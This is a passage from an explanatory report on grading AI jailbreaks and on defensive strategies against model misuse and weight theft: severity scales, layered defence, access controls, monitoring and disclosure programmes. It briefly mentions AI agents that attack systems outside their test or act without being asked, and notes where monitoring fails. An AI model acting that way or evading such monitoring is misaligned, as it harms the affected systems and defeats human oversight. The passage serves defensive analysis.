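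Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer would score zero.

The scale separates skill at hacking from skill at prompting models, though both are often called "expertise". A jailbreak that helps skilled hackers but requires great skill at prompting could score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization. The two scores give a better idea of who could exploit the gap than a label such as "sophisticated attacker" does.

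Adding the scores can understate how serious a narrow jailbreak is. A jailbreak that works on only one software flaw gets zero for breadth, even if the flaw affects millions of computers. Anthropic lets evaluators raise the level in such cases, which is sensible but makes the result depend on their judgment.

Comparing each model with existing tools can also hide a gradual increase in risk, which the Forum's 2025 report calls "risk creep". Suppose companies keep releasing models that are each slightly more dangerous than their competitors' latest one. After ten releases, an attacker might be able to do much more than at the start. Comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date would reveal this, but it might penalise a careful company for dangers that others had already created.

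The industry has begun work on a common version. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Frontier Model Forum has published its own draft with four similar measures, each scored from zero to three. In the draft, the score for capability gain limits how high or low the overall rating can be. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the scale yet.

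Neither scale can rank every gap in the twelve-cell example, because both assess only jailbreaks that someone has already found, and only for hacking. They don't cover a thief who has the weights and doesn't need a jailbreak, or an agent that attacks without being asked. Developers could ask similar questions about those threats, but they would need different measures of effort and skill.

### Three strategies and the gaps they leave

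Developers can keep a narrow scope and state which threats they exclude, list and test for more threats, or rely on measures that work against many kinds of attacker.

| Strategy | Main advantage | Gaps that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope with declared exclusions | Concentrates money and experts on a few serious threats | Everything excluded, and anything nobody thought of |
| Wider enumeration | Finds overlooked attackers and combinations | Threats missing from the list, or on it but untested |
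| Measures that depend less on the attacker | Can stop attackers whom nobody named | Attacks that look legitimate, avoid the protected system or do harm too quickly |

A narrow scope makes most sense when one threat is much worse than the others or when testing it requires rare specialists. It also avoids blocking people over minor risks. But declaring a threat out of scope does not make anyone else responsible for covering it. Anthropic, for example, hoped for government help against state attackers and did not get it. Exclusions can also become outdated as models improve, so each one needs a date or a test result that triggers a review.

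Listing more threats takes little effort and could have caught some of the gaps described earlier, such as an agent that attacks systems outside its test. But a long list can make a company look better protected than it is. Vassilev's argument about finite guardrails implies that no list of attacks will ever be complete, and in the twelve-cell example, six plausible threats went untested even though the staff had named them. The list gives a more accurate picture if the company publishes which entries it has tested, at least in broad terms that don't help attackers.

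The third strategy begins with what the company controls instead of who might attack it. It includes several measures, each of which fails in its own way:

- **Layered defence** gives an attacker more obstacles, and FAR.AI's results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that it can work well in chat. It adds little if every layer misses the same attack.
- **Access controls** keep the most dangerous abilities away from most people. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, only to selected organisations. This does not stop a trusted user who turns hostile or a thief who steals that user's login.
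- **Monitoring** can reveal misuse that got past the other measures, but it struggles when an attacker uses accounts that the company cannot link.
- **Fast response** limits how long a known gap stays open, but someone has to find the gap and report it first.

Developers already use many of these measures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimum standard of only those defences that AI companies already run in their products. This is a strong argument that such protection is feasible, at least for companies with similar resources. It does not show that the same defences would stop theft or restrain an AI agent inside a company.

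Fast response also depends on outsiders reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start putting preliminary protections in place for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

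Each of these measures depends to some extent on a threat model. OpenAI's isolated test environment, for example, did not account for agents that worked together. A company that limits how fast data can leave its network must still decide whether a thief might have a week or a year to take it. But it may not need to know whether the thief works for a gang or a government, so these measures can cover more attackers than a guardrail built around one type of attacker.

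How much developers can rely on fast response depends mainly on the type of harm. If a new jailbreak helps criminals write scam emails, a fix within a day may prevent most of the damage. If it helps someone release a dangerous virus, a fix the next day is too late, so developers have to anticipate that threat and test their defences before releasing the model. Developers also can't fix a copy of the model once someone has stolen its weights.
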